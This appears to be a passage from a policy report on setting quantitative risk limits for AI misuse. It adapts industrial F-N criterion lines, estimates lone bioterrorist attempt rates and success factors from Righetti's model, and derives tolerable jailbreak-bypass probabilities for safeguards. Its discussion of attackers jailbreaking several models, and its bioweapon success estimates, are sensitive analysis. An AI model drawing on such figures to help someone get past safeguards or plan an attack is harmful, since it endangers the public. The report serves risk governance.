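In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers leave a margin of safety and act on a "substantial" increase in risk rather than wait for a severe one. The margin depends partly on which number the developer compares with the limit. Suppose a study finds that a model raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task by 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 7, and the limit is 5. The average is within the limit, but the upper end of the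 interval exceeds it. Raman and colleagues allow either comparison, but say that a larger study is needed when the interval includes the limit.

They also recommend setting some thresholds without regard to safeguards, because jailbreaks and retraining could defeat almost all safeguards at the time. In the basic equation this sets b to 100%, so a developer may release a model only if its added risk Δ is already below T. The rule still makes sense for models with open weights, which anyone can download and retrain. It now looks too strict for models that a company runs on its own servers, given that Anthropic went at least six months without learning of a highly effective public universal jailbreak.

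The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition fixes a position on the horizontal axis of an F-N graph, but a criterion line also requires a yearly frequency, which the framework did not give.

The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding, though it does not require numbers either. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the Code requires developers to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin that allows for later improvements in a model's capabilities, evaluations that miss some of what it can do, and people who get around its safeguards. Developers may express their risk estimates as probability distributions or in words such as "moderate". Ziosi and colleagues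 find that developers often leave the margin out. They list the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, among those who have offered guidance on making capability thresholds more robust with risk tiers and scenarios of harm.

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare nuclear energy, aviation and other dangerous technologies to give AI regulators a starting point. But numerical limits are harder to apply to AI than general methods, because each limit was set for a particular kind of hazard.

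### Dividing a limit among models and companies

A criterion line usually covers one plant. A limit for AI could cover one model, all of one company's models and services, or the whole industry, and the choice changes how many deaths the limit permits in total. If each model may add one expected death a year and there are twenty models on the market, the industry may add twenty. Under a per-model limit, a company would also gain a new allowance with every release, much as each new plant gets its own allowance under a per-site limit.

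Regulators can avoid this by setting a limit on total risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses rocket launches, used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues recount that it then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90 in a million. An AI regulator could likewise set a limit for all misuse and divide it among types of weapon and among companies. Developers seldom do this in their own frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers judge each risk separately and often do not state how much risk a model may pose overall.

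Dividing a limit among chemical plants works because each plant has its own accidents. AI companies all face the same pool of attackers, though, and an attacker who fails with one model can try the next. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models to the ten attackers a year in the invented example. With unrestricted help, those attackers would cause a total of 100 extra deaths a year.

| How attackers behave | Bypass probability of each model | Chance that an attacker gets help | Extra deaths a year |
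| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each picks one model at random | 1% for all five | 1% | 1 |
| Each tries all five | 1% for all five | 4.9% | 4.9 |
| Each picks one model at random | 1% for four, 50% for one | 10.8% | 10.8 |
| Each tries all five | 1% for four, 50% for one | 52% | 52 |

The table assumes that success with one model is independent of success with the others. If a jailbreak always worked on all five models or on none, attackers would gain nothing by trying them all.

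If attackers stay with one model, every company can set b* at 1%, however many competitors it has. If attackers try all five models, each company must reduce its bypass probability to about 0.2% to keep the toll at one death a year. If one company is careless, the others can do little to reduce the toll. When the four careful companies cut their bypass probability from 1% to 0.1%, the toll in the last row falls only from 52 deaths to 50. If the careless company instead cuts its own to 1%, the toll falls to 4.9.

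A careful company might object that its safeguards are pointless if attackers can get what they want elsewhere. The legal test of whether the harm would have happened but for the model supports this objection. If two companies offer the same unprotected model, withdrawing only one changes nothing. By this test, neither company adds any risk, although together they add 100 deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may behave recklessly if each counts its competitors' expected models as part of the background.

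A regulator can rule out that excuse by calculating each company's b* as if no competing model existed, and tightening it if attackers try several models. Safeguards on the best model also save lives if the unprotected alternative is less capable. Suppose an open model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and the best protected model would raise it to 2%. Keeping attackers away from the better model prevents up to 50 deaths a year. The open model still adds 50 deaths a year, far above the tolerable toll of one, and other companies' safeguards can't prevent those deaths.

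It seems best to assess compliance for each company as a whole. HSE treated everything that one company controls at one location as a single activity, and an AI company similarly controls which of its models it offers. Only a government can enforce a total for the industry, because no company can make its competitors improve. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in civil aviation, the regulator rather than the individual company sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

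A limit needs a defined period as well as a defined unit. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months, which matches the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A yearly limit should therefore count all the deaths that a year's use of a model will eventually cause. If it counted only deaths within the same year, a new model would look safer than it is.

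### Total risk and added risk

Suppose a government applied the British criterion line to mass killing as a whole. In the invented example, attackers without AI succeed once in ten years and kill 1,000 people. The line 0.01/n permits an attack of that size once in 100,000 years, so the rate without AI already exceeds the limit by a factor of 10,000. No safeguard on a model could bring the total below the line. If the government applied the line literally, it would have to ban a model that added no risk, and even one that prevented a few attacks.

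For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer to limit the increase in risk. They want the limit set in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. Industrial practice is similar. A chemical plant's F-N curve shows only accidents at that plant, not floods, road crashes or accidents at other plants, so a criterion line already limits added risk.

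Investigators can usually tell that an explosion happened at a plant, though, whereas an attack that succeeds with an AI model's help might have succeeded without it. The added risk is the difference between the estimated risk with the model and the estimated risk without it, and the second estimate describes conditions that no longer exist.

Analysts also have to check where on the F-N graph the increase appears. If a model raises the death toll of each successful attack from 100 to 1,000 without making more attacks succeed, the frequency of attacks that kill 100 or more does not change. The whole increase lies between 101 and 1,000 deaths. Analysts who test only at 100 deaths would miss it, although the expected toll has risen tenfold.

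A limit on added risk can also fail gradually if the baseline moves. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. Suppose a company may add one expected death a year relative to its previous model. After ten releases, it could have added ten expected deaths a year while passing every test. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Raman and colleagues warn that comparing new models with existing ones could let risk grow exponentially, and are most concerned about open-weights models, which a developer cannot withdraw after release.

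European transport regulation has a stricter rule that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This rule would stop the drift, but it would also lock in whatever risk existing models pose.

The better remedy is to fix the baseline at a world without AI models, as Clymer and colleagues do. Evidence about such a world will get weaker with time. Researchers can still measure how a model changes people's chance of success by giving it to half the participants in a study and withholding it from the rest, but they cannot observe how many people would have attempted an attack if the models had never existed. Even a rough estimate against the fixed baseline shows the accumulated increase, which a comparison with last year's model misses, however precise it is.

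### From thousands of deaths to millions

Engineers drew the criterion lines for accidents that kill between one person and a few thousand. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts near the top of that range, and a deliberately started pandemic could kill millions. If the lines were extended to a million deaths, the British line would permit one such event every 100 million years, and the Dutch line would permit one every quadrillion years, about 70,000 times the age of the universe.

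Industrial limits already differ widely for an accident that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey by Sandia National Laboratories in which the acceptable frequency of such an accident ranged from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. British limits for transporting dangerous goods set the threshold for unacceptable risk at 1 in 10,000 a year. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels set it at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. A developer who wanted a lenient target and a campaigner who wanted a strict one could therefore both cite a respectable precedent.

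A defender of extending the lines can answer that a slope of −1 isn't specific to small accidents, because it gives every death the same weight at any scale. This is a fair reply if only deaths are counted. But a disaster that killed a million people could also bring down a government or an economy, which a thousand separate chemical accidents would not. Høj's advice to estimate such consequences and include them is hard to follow at this scale, because the evidence comes from a handful of wars and pandemics.

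The largest attacks also dominate the calculation. Suppose that 99 in 100 successful attacks in the invented example kill 1,000 people and one in 100 kills a million. The average death toll rises from 1,000 to about 11,000, and the rare attack accounts for 91% of it. With T still at one death a year, b* falls from 1% to 0.09%. If one in ten successful attacks kills a million, b* falls to 0.01%. The target therefore depends mostly on a guess about an event that has no record.

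Some industrial regulators end the line at a maximum death toll. Doing the same for AI would require safeguards that never fail for any model that could help someone start a pandemic, which in practice means banning such models. A government might instead set one limit for attacks that kill thousands and another for attacks that kill millions, and defend each separately. It would still have to choose the numbers, but it would no longer claim to derive them from a rule for gas tanks.

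### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Limits for accidents assume that failure rates do not react to precautions, but attackers look for the weakest point, share what works and try again. Last year's rate may therefore be a poor predictor of next year's, and a developer has to keep re-estimating b after release.

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have nevertheless applied acceptable-risk criteria to terrorism. In *Hardly Existential* (2010), they compared the yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack with the levels regulators accept for other hazards. They put an American's chance at about 1 in 3.5 million, below the common benchmark of 1 in a million, and argued that heavy spending to reduce it further was hard to justify.

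Mueller and Stewart's comparison shows that people can count deliberate killings and hold them to a limit just as they do accidents. But the record behind it is thin, because most of the American deaths happened on one day in 2001, and one more attack of that size would have nearly doubled the estimate. The low rate may also be partly due to the spending they questioned. And a record of past terrorism cannot show what novices might do with advice from an AI model.

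A limit on individual risk is a poor guide for a product that could endanger everyone. If each of the 5,000 people living near a chemical plant has a 1 in a million chance of being killed by it each year, we would expect one death every 200 years. If all eight billion people faced the same risk, we would expect 8,000 deaths a year. A limit that is strict enough for a chemical plant would therefore allow several large massacres a year, so a limit for AI misuse has to be a limit on societal risk.

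The victims' lack of consent is a reason for a strict limit. The Dutch policy factor β is 10,000 times higher for mountaineering than for a factory next door, largely because climbers choose the danger. People who die in a biological attack have not chosen it, and may never have used an AI model.

The benefits of AI are a reason to set a higher limit, but nobody has a good method for weighing them. Koessler and colleagues describe a method from shipping, where regulators used aviation's revenue as a measure of its benefits, calculated the revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. To use invented figures, if airlines earned $1 billion per death, an AI company that earned $50 billion a year would be allowed to cause 50 deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue leaves out many benefits, such as scientific advances. Revenue can also overstate benefits, since a company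 that doubled its prices without losing customers would be allowed twice as many deaths.

A regulator could also apply the British ALARP rule to companies below the limit. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey supported this for AI (0.90). In the invented example, the rule would require little of a company. Halving b from 1% to 0.5% would prevent half a death a year, which is worth £500,000 at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death. A company could probably refuse a classifier that cost tens of millions of pounds, or one that blocked many legitimate biologists.

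Nearly everything then depends on T and who chooses it. The survey's respondents firmly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally decide, because the harm falls on outsiders, and companies have weaker incentives to prevent it.

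## Estimating how many attackers there are

Besides the tolerable toll T, the division needs the added risk Δ, which depends on how many people would try to use a model for mass killing and how much its help would improve their chances. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated both quantities for one kind of attack, using population figures, case histories and expert opinion. He wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation.

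The attackers in Righetti's model are individuals or groups of up to five who act without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. They try to release an engineered virus that spreads from person to person, and he counts it as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes governments, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo (the Japanese cult that made sarin gas after failing with biological agents), and agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax. Righetti therefore suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

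### The six factors

The model is a multiplication:

**people × laboratory success × practical success × rate of trying × chance of an epidemic × deaths = expected deaths a year**

Righetti divides people into three groups: biologists with doctorates in laboratory work, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field, and others who could pay for the equipment. In the table, an arrow shows where AI help changes a value.

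| Factor | Biologists | Science graduates | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Rate of trying, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
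| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The values with AI are for a hypothetical model without safeguards. In a three-month randomised trial, this model would raise the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It would also help graduates draw up attack plans that a panel of security experts judges satisfactory.

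The number of people is the best-documented factor. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti counted the equivalent of 16 years of graduates in the working-age population, rather than the 45 that age alone would suggest, because older year groups were smaller and some of their skills are out of date. He assumed that 60% could afford the equipment, and multiplied by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gave about 87,000 biologists, which he rounded to 100,000. He then raised the estimate to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

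Laboratory success is much less certain, and Righetti knew of no public experiment on how well novices do at such work when he wrote. In 2024, a panel of 12 experts put a novice's chance of success at 0 to 5% and a highly skilled person's at 55 to 75%. A survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biologists. At the extremes, some experts Righetti interviewed thought even a trained biologist would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed.

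These percentages are averages that include people who give up early. Of attackers who spend at least a month on a weapon, Righetti expects about a third to continue for three months, a sixth for six months and a twelfth for a year. Without AI, people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the graduates' total chance of success.

The step from 1% to 11% may be too large, because participants in a trial have money and encouragement to keep going for three months, while two-thirds of real attackers would stop sooner. If those who stop gain nothing and the rest gain 10 percentage points, the average rises by only about 3 points, to 4%. Attackers who continue longer than the trial might gain more than 10 points, which would raise the average.

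### The row labelled "caught or stopped"

Besides making the virus in a laboratory, an attacker has to get materials, avoid the police and release the virus. Righetti's summary tables label the factor for these steps as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the figures must be success rates. His discussion of the factor gives nearly the same figures (65%, 26% and 26%) as rates of operational success, and he explains that he gave biologists the better odds. His totals also fit only this reading. He estimates that 33,000 biologists would succeed in the laboratory and that 22,000 of them, or two-thirds, could carry out the whole attack. If the figures were capture rates, only 11,000 would remain, and novices would get through more often than experts.

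The rate for novices is unclear even after this correction. One summary table has 33% instead of 26%. In the text, Righetti argues for 50%, because anyone who can succeed in the laboratory is probably also better than most at avoiding practical mistakes. His printed count of graduates who could carry out an attack implies 40%. Using 50% instead of 26% would raise the number of capable graduates from 52,000 to 100,000, a small change compared with the uncertainty about how many people try.

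In Righetti's model, AI help doesn't change this factor, even though the hypothetical AI is good at planning attacks. He assumed that two effects cancel out. The AI improves everyone's plans, but it also helps less capable people get through the laboratory stage, and they are more likely to make mistakes afterwards.

### Epidemics and deaths

Righetti estimated the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that known viruses include one that could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely. This gives 16%, which he rounded to 20%. Survey answers about whether a suitable virus exists clustered near zero and near certainty, so he gave them little weight and relied on private conversations with experts.

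Righetti bases the death toll on the record of natural epidemics. It ranges from 100,000 to 10 million, and the largest epidemics pull the average up to 2.5 million. In a further scenario, where the AI also helps to discover new viruses, Righetti raises the chance of an epidemic to 30% and the average toll to 10 million.

In the model, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15% without AI, or about one every 670 years, and 1.05% with AI, or one every 95 years. AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, so the added risk Δ is 12,000 deaths a year.

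These death tolls are lower than the product of the factors. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people with a probability of 0.15% a year causes 3,750 expected deaths, not 2,000, and at 1.05% it causes about 26,000, not 14,000. The figures differ because Righetti ran a simulation in which every factor varied within its range, and reported the median result. An expected toll is a mean, which is higher than the median when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest. An analyst who wants Δ should therefore not use the 12,000 uncorrected.

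### How Righetti set the rate of trying

The rate of trying is the share of a group who, in a given year, spend at least a month trying to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic. Nobody has succeeded, and few are known to have tried, so Righetti looked for events that might be about as common as these attempts. He expressed each as a rate per million people a year.

| Evidence | Rate per million people a year | How he used it |
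| --- | --- | --- |
| Past attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | About 0.01 | Estimate for science graduates |
| Plots to assassinate American presidents | About 0.1 | Estimate for people in general |
| Extreme beliefs that could justify an epidemic | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey answers about science graduates | Under 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |
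| Survey answers about biologists | 1 to 100 | Upper bound |

For the CBRN estimate, he asked which past attackers would plausibly have chosen an epidemic if they could have caused one. He estimated about two science graduates in 30 years, which is 0.003 per million a year among 20 million graduates. His appendix instead reaches 0.01 using a database of 13 individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. About half of those whose education is known had degrees. Few of the 13 were trying to start an epidemic, so the higher figure includes attackers with more modest aims.

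The presidential comparison contains a larger slip. The United States had about 175 million adults on average over the nearly 80 years since the Second World War, or about 14 billion person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year). Righetti counts 32 plots in that period. The appendix correctly finds one plot per 400 million person-years, which is 0.0025 per million. The main text instead divides all 32 plots by 400 million person-years and gets 0.08 per million (rounded to 0.1), which is about 30 times too high.

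This matters because Righetti relied mainly on these comparisons when he chose 0.03 for science graduates. On a logarithmic scale, 0.03 is about halfway between 0.01 and 0.1. If the presidential figure is 0.0025 rather than 0.1, the halfway point is 0.005, six times lower. He presents 0.03 as a judgement, not a midpoint, so the correction doesn't determine a new value, but it removes much of the support for the old one. The appendix ends with a rate of one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, 30 times lower than the rate in the main text.

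The rate of 0.03 also looks high compared with other kinds of violence. The appendix counts 158 public mass shootings in the United States from 1976 to 2018, or about 0.015 per million adults a year. Righetti expects attempts to cause an epidemic to be at least ten times rarer than mass shootings, serial murders or suicides by airline pilots. Yet the rate he adopted for graduates is twice that of public mass shootings. His expectation is compatible with that rate only if the records miss most attempts.

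The estimate from extreme beliefs starts with people who might welcome an epidemic, such as members of apocalyptic sects or people who think humanity should die out. Righetti compared the sizes of online forums to guess that about 0.2% of American adults hold such views. He then estimated how often believers act violently, based on jihadists, the far right and environmental protesters, and what share of the violent ones would choose a pandemic. His median estimate is one attempt in ten years among 210 million Americans, or about 0.0005 per million people per year. Forum membership is weak evidence of belief, since many members are joking. He treated the result as a lower bound because some attackers have no ideology, or find one afterwards.

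The survey answers vary too widely to narrow the estimate much. At 0.01 per million, 20 million graduates would make one attempt every five years. At 100 per million, they would make 2,000 a year. Two respondents' answers implied a rate of one in a thousand, or 20,000 graduates a year, which Righetti called absurd. He suspected that some people had misread the question.

Righetti chose a rate of 0.3 per million for biologists, ten times his rate for graduates, and 0.01 per million for others. His ranges for biologists and graduates extend a factor of ten above and below these values. Reviewers also disagreed about the ranking. Several thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism because they have better careers to lose, while others thought they were more likely to.

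### Why records of terrorism mislead

Righetti gives several reasons not to take the rate of attempts directly from past cases, the most important being that many cases never reach a database. American state and local police do not have to report plots that they stop, and may prefer not to publicise them. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it, which would be at least 30 times the recorded rate. If records of attempted epidemics were equally incomplete, a recorded rate of 0.001 per million would mean a true rate of 0.03 per million.

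Ricin may be a poor guide, however. It is a simpler project than an engineered virus, so many people might consider it without leaving a trace. Someone who spends months setting up a laboratory has more chances to attract attention, although the authorities have sometimes found illegal laboratories only by accident. The ricin estimate is also an opinion from interviews, which outsiders cannot check. Righetti expects government agencies with access to secret information to be better placed than academic researchers to narrow this factor.

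Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no connection to an organised group carried out about half of them. An average over quiet decades would have missed that rise. Heavy news coverage of one attempt to cause an epidemic could inspire others, as coverage of suicides and mass shootings seems to have done. However, the COVID-19 pandemic does not appear to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. A single yearly rate does not show that several attackers may appear together after years with none.

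Skill and intent are probably connected. A biologist is more likely to think of using a biological weapon, and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. People may also be more willing to try something they expect to succeed at. A novice who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to start than someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance.

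Past cases therefore come from a time when most people who wanted to cause an epidemic could see that they would fail. A capable AI model might lead more people to try by making success easier. Righetti therefore doubles the rate of trying for science graduates and others in the AI scenario, though he has no data for the size of the increase. The increase also depends on what people believe about the model, so safeguards that are known to work might prevent part of it.

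### Three different counts

Reports of these estimates can easily confuse people who could succeed at an attack, people who try, and people who try and could succeed. Righetti's headline count, which rises from 89,000 without AI to 981,000 with it, covers people who could succeed, nearly all of whom would never consider attempting an attack.

All three counts can be calculated from the factors in Righetti's table. The number who could succeed is the number of people multiplied by the two success rates. The number who try each year is the number of people multiplied by the rate of trying. The number who try and could succeed is the product of all four factors. The results below are this report's calculations, not Righetti's.

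| Count | Biologists | Science graduates | Others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could succeed, without AI | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,000 |
| Could succeed, with AI | 40,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1.13 million |
| Try in a year, without AI | 0.045 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Try in a year, with AI | 0.045 | 1.2 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Try in a year and could succeed, without AI | 0.006 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
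| Try in a year and could succeed, with AI | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.057 |

The calculation uses the central value of each factor and treats the "caught or stopped" row as success rates. Its totals for people who could succeed differ from Righetti's 89,000 and 981,000 because he took his from the simulation. Part of the gap may also come from the laboratory success rate for others, which is 0.1% in his summary and 0.05% in the detailed discussion. At 0.05%, the total without AI would be 98,000.

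Without AI, about three people a year would attempt an attack, but a capable attacker would appear only about once every 120 years. With AI, five people a year would try, and a capable attacker would appear every 18 years. One in five capable attackers would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it, close to Righetti's estimates.

AI help also changes who the capable attackers are. Without it, about three-quarters are biologists, although biologists make fewer than one in 50 attempts. With it, 60% are science graduates and only 21% are biologists. In this model, safeguards that stop novices but not experts would therefore remove most of the added risk.

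The attempt rate *a* in the basic equation corresponds to the people who try. Using the 89,000 people who could succeed would overstate it by a factor of about 34,000. Using the 0.008 capable attackers a year and then multiplying by the chance of success would understate the risk by a factor of about 90 to 300, because the 0.008 already includes that chance, which is 0.3% per attempt without AI and 1.1% with it.

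The number of attempts also rises with AI, so a single value of *a* cannot describe the cases with and without it. It is simpler to calculate the expected deaths in each case and subtract. If the rate of trying stayed the same, AI help would raise the number of capable attackers about fourfold instead of sevenfold.

The estimated number of attackers depends on how long someone must keep trying to be counted. Righetti uses a cut-off of one month, which gives 2.6 people a year. Of these, about 0.8 people a year would continue for three months and 0.2 for a full year. A longer cut-off would require a higher success rate, because Righetti's rates already account for people who give up.

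The assumption that skill and willingness are unrelated within each group may matter more. Righetti gives biologists a higher rate of trying than graduates, but the multiplication treats the most and least capable graduates as equally willing. If the capable members of every group were five times as willing as average, 2.6 people a year would still try, but 0.04 of them could succeed instead of 0.008, and expected deaths would also be five times higher. If capable people were less willing, perhaps because they have more to lose, the risk would be lower.

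Past cases provide a rough check on the estimate of 2.6 attempts a year. At that rate, about 80 individuals or small groups would have spent at least a month on an epidemic weapon between 1993 and 2024. The database lists 13 individuals who sought any biological agent other than a toxin. Fewer people had the necessary education and money in the 1990s, so the expected number should be somewhat lower than 80. Even so, either most cases are missing from the records or the estimated rate is several times too high. People without science degrees account for two of the 2.6 attempts, and one reviewer thought it extremely unlikely that such people would make a meaningful attempt. Excluding them would lower the expected number to about 20, which is much closer to the record, and would hardly change the number of capable attackers.

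### How far others agreed

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and entered their own values for each factor. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of the death toll rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This is closer agreement than one might expect on such a speculative subject, but the reviewers had first read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, so they may have anchored on his numbers. For some factors, individual reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

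The larger survey is a better test because its 68 respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates. On the most similar questions, their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from about 0.3% to about 2%, roughly twice his figures. He suggests that their baseline is higher partly because they also counted laboratory accidents. The totals in the two surveys are far more alike than the answers about individual factors. People who disagree about how many attackers exist can still agree about deaths if their other assumptions offset the difference, so agreement on the total does not confirm the attacker count.

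Righetti's central estimate also differs between versions. The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the rise at 0.1% to 0.6% a year, with about 10,000 expected deaths, while the full text has 0.15% to 1.0% and 12,000 additional deaths. The gap is small compared with his 90% credible interval for deaths with AI of about 1,000 to 305,000 a year.

### Cyberattacks

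Cyberattackers are far more numerous, and their attacks often leave visible damage. Analysts can therefore start from observed behaviour instead of asking how many people might attempt something that has never happened. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) does this for worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. A worm is a program that spreads by itself between computers.

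From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states have carried out the major attacks in recent years. This history suggests that many individuals were willing to launch worms and stopped because they lost the ability. If AI restored that ability, many might start again. Biological terrorism has no comparable period in which the means were widely available and researchers could observe how many people used them.

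In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Because the attacks followed so quickly, Halstead and Righetti conclude that obtaining such tools is the main technical obstacle for attackers.

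Their model multiplies the capability of different kinds of attacker by their willingness to attack and by the damage. In the AI scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers who work alone can develop tools of this quality in three months of full-time effort. They estimate the added damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By default, anyone in the scenario can download the AI model, so there are no safeguards and this figure is the dollar equivalent of Δ.

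The estimate still depends heavily on opinion. Each round of the supporting survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed about how willing states were to launch worms and how capable the middle tier of attackers was. The median specialist expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model has since become much better at developing such tools. Plentiful data about past attackers reduces the uncertainty about willingness but does not remove it. The early record of worms may be an outdated guide to motives, since a hobbyist who released one in 2000 did not necessarily want to destroy data.

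For cyberattacks, analysts must also distinguish attackers from attempts. SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk, has modelled nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattack, multiplying the number of actors by the number of attempts each makes. A lone attacker with a virus might make one attempt in a lifetime, but a criminal group can attack a new company every week. Suppose that 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, and that safeguards let 1% of groups get a model's help for everything they do. On average, one group would get help and use it in 50 attempts a year. An analyst who counted each group as a single attempt would expect only one assisted attempt.

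## From a tolerable toll to a required bypass probability

For epidemics started by lone attackers, every number in the division except the tolerable toll T comes from Righetti's estimates. In his central case, the added risk Δ is 12,000 deaths a year on top of a baseline of 2,000, or 0.9 percentage points on top of a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti wanted to help decision-makers judge what safeguards are worth, but he did not work out how often safeguards can fail without exceeding a tolerable toll, so the values of b* below are this report's calculations from his figures.

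A decision-maker could state the tolerable extra risk as a number of deaths, take it from a criterion line, or set it as a percentage of the baseline risk. Depending on the choice, the tolerable failure rate for safeguards could be as high as 1 in 60 attackers or as low as 1 in 1.8 million.

### A fixed number of deaths

If a government accepts 100 extra deaths a year worldwide, dividing T by Δ gives:

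**b\* = 100 / 12,000 = 0.83%, or 1 attacker in 120**

If it accepts only one extra death a year, b* is 0.0083%, or 1 attacker in 12,000.

These deaths would come in rare epidemics. The model would cause one additional epidemic about every 13,000 years if b were 0.83%, and one every 1.3 million years if b were 0.0083%. The safeguards could fail much more often than that, because most attackers would not succeed even with the model's help. On the central values of Righetti's factors, about five people a year would try if such a model were available. The model would help one of them every 23 years if b were 0.83%, and every 2,300 years if b were 0.0083%.

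Neither toll has any official standing. A limit on individual risk of 1 in a million a year would allow 8,000 deaths a year worldwide. That would put b* at 67%, so the safeguards could fail against two attackers in three.

A government could also weigh costs against lives, as British regulators do for risks below their upper limit. Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million, following the US emergency agency FEMA. Each percentage point of b corresponds to 120 deaths a year, so cutting b from 2% to 1% would be worth about $1 billion a year. On these figures, an expensive classifier could easily be worth its cost, even if it also inconvenienced many biologists.

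The figure of 12,000 deaths is probably too low because it is a difference between medians. Multiplying the central values gives about 22,500 deaths a year, which would nearly halve both targets, to 0.44% and 0.0044%.

### A criterion line extended to epidemics

The British anchor point is 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. Righetti's epidemics kill more than 10,000 people, and 10,000 is 200 times the anchor's 50. On a line with a slope of −1, the permitted frequency is therefore 200 times lower, or 1 in a million a year. With a slope of −2, it is 200² (40,000) times lower, or 5 in a billion a year.

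An AI model that gave every attacker unrestricted help would add 0.009 epidemics a year. The required bypass probability is the permitted frequency divided by this number:

**slope −1: b\* = 0.000001 / 0.009, or about 1 in 9,000**

**slope −2: b\* = 0.000000005 / 0.009, or about 1 in 1.8 million**

Both results apply the line only to the risk the model adds, because the baseline of 0.15% a year is already 1,500 times the permitted frequency if the line has a slope of −1, and 300,000 times if the slope is −2.

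The value of b* depends on the line's anchor as well as its slope. The older British line for transporting dangerous goods is ten times higher and would give a b* of 1 in 900. The Dutch line for industrial sites would give 1 in 900 million.

Checking the line only at 10,000 deaths is also lenient, because a criterion line applies to every death toll. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, so about 95% of epidemics would kill at least 100,000 people and about 5% would kill at least 10 million. The table applies the line with a slope of −1 at each of these points.

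| Deaths, n or more | Extra frequency a year with unrestricted help | Permitted frequency a year | b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0086 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 86,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00045 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 450,000 |

A regulator who enforced the whole line would have to use the strictest of these values, so b* would be no more than 1 in 450,000. With a slope of −2, the value at 10 million deaths would be 1 in 90 billion, which is useless as a target.

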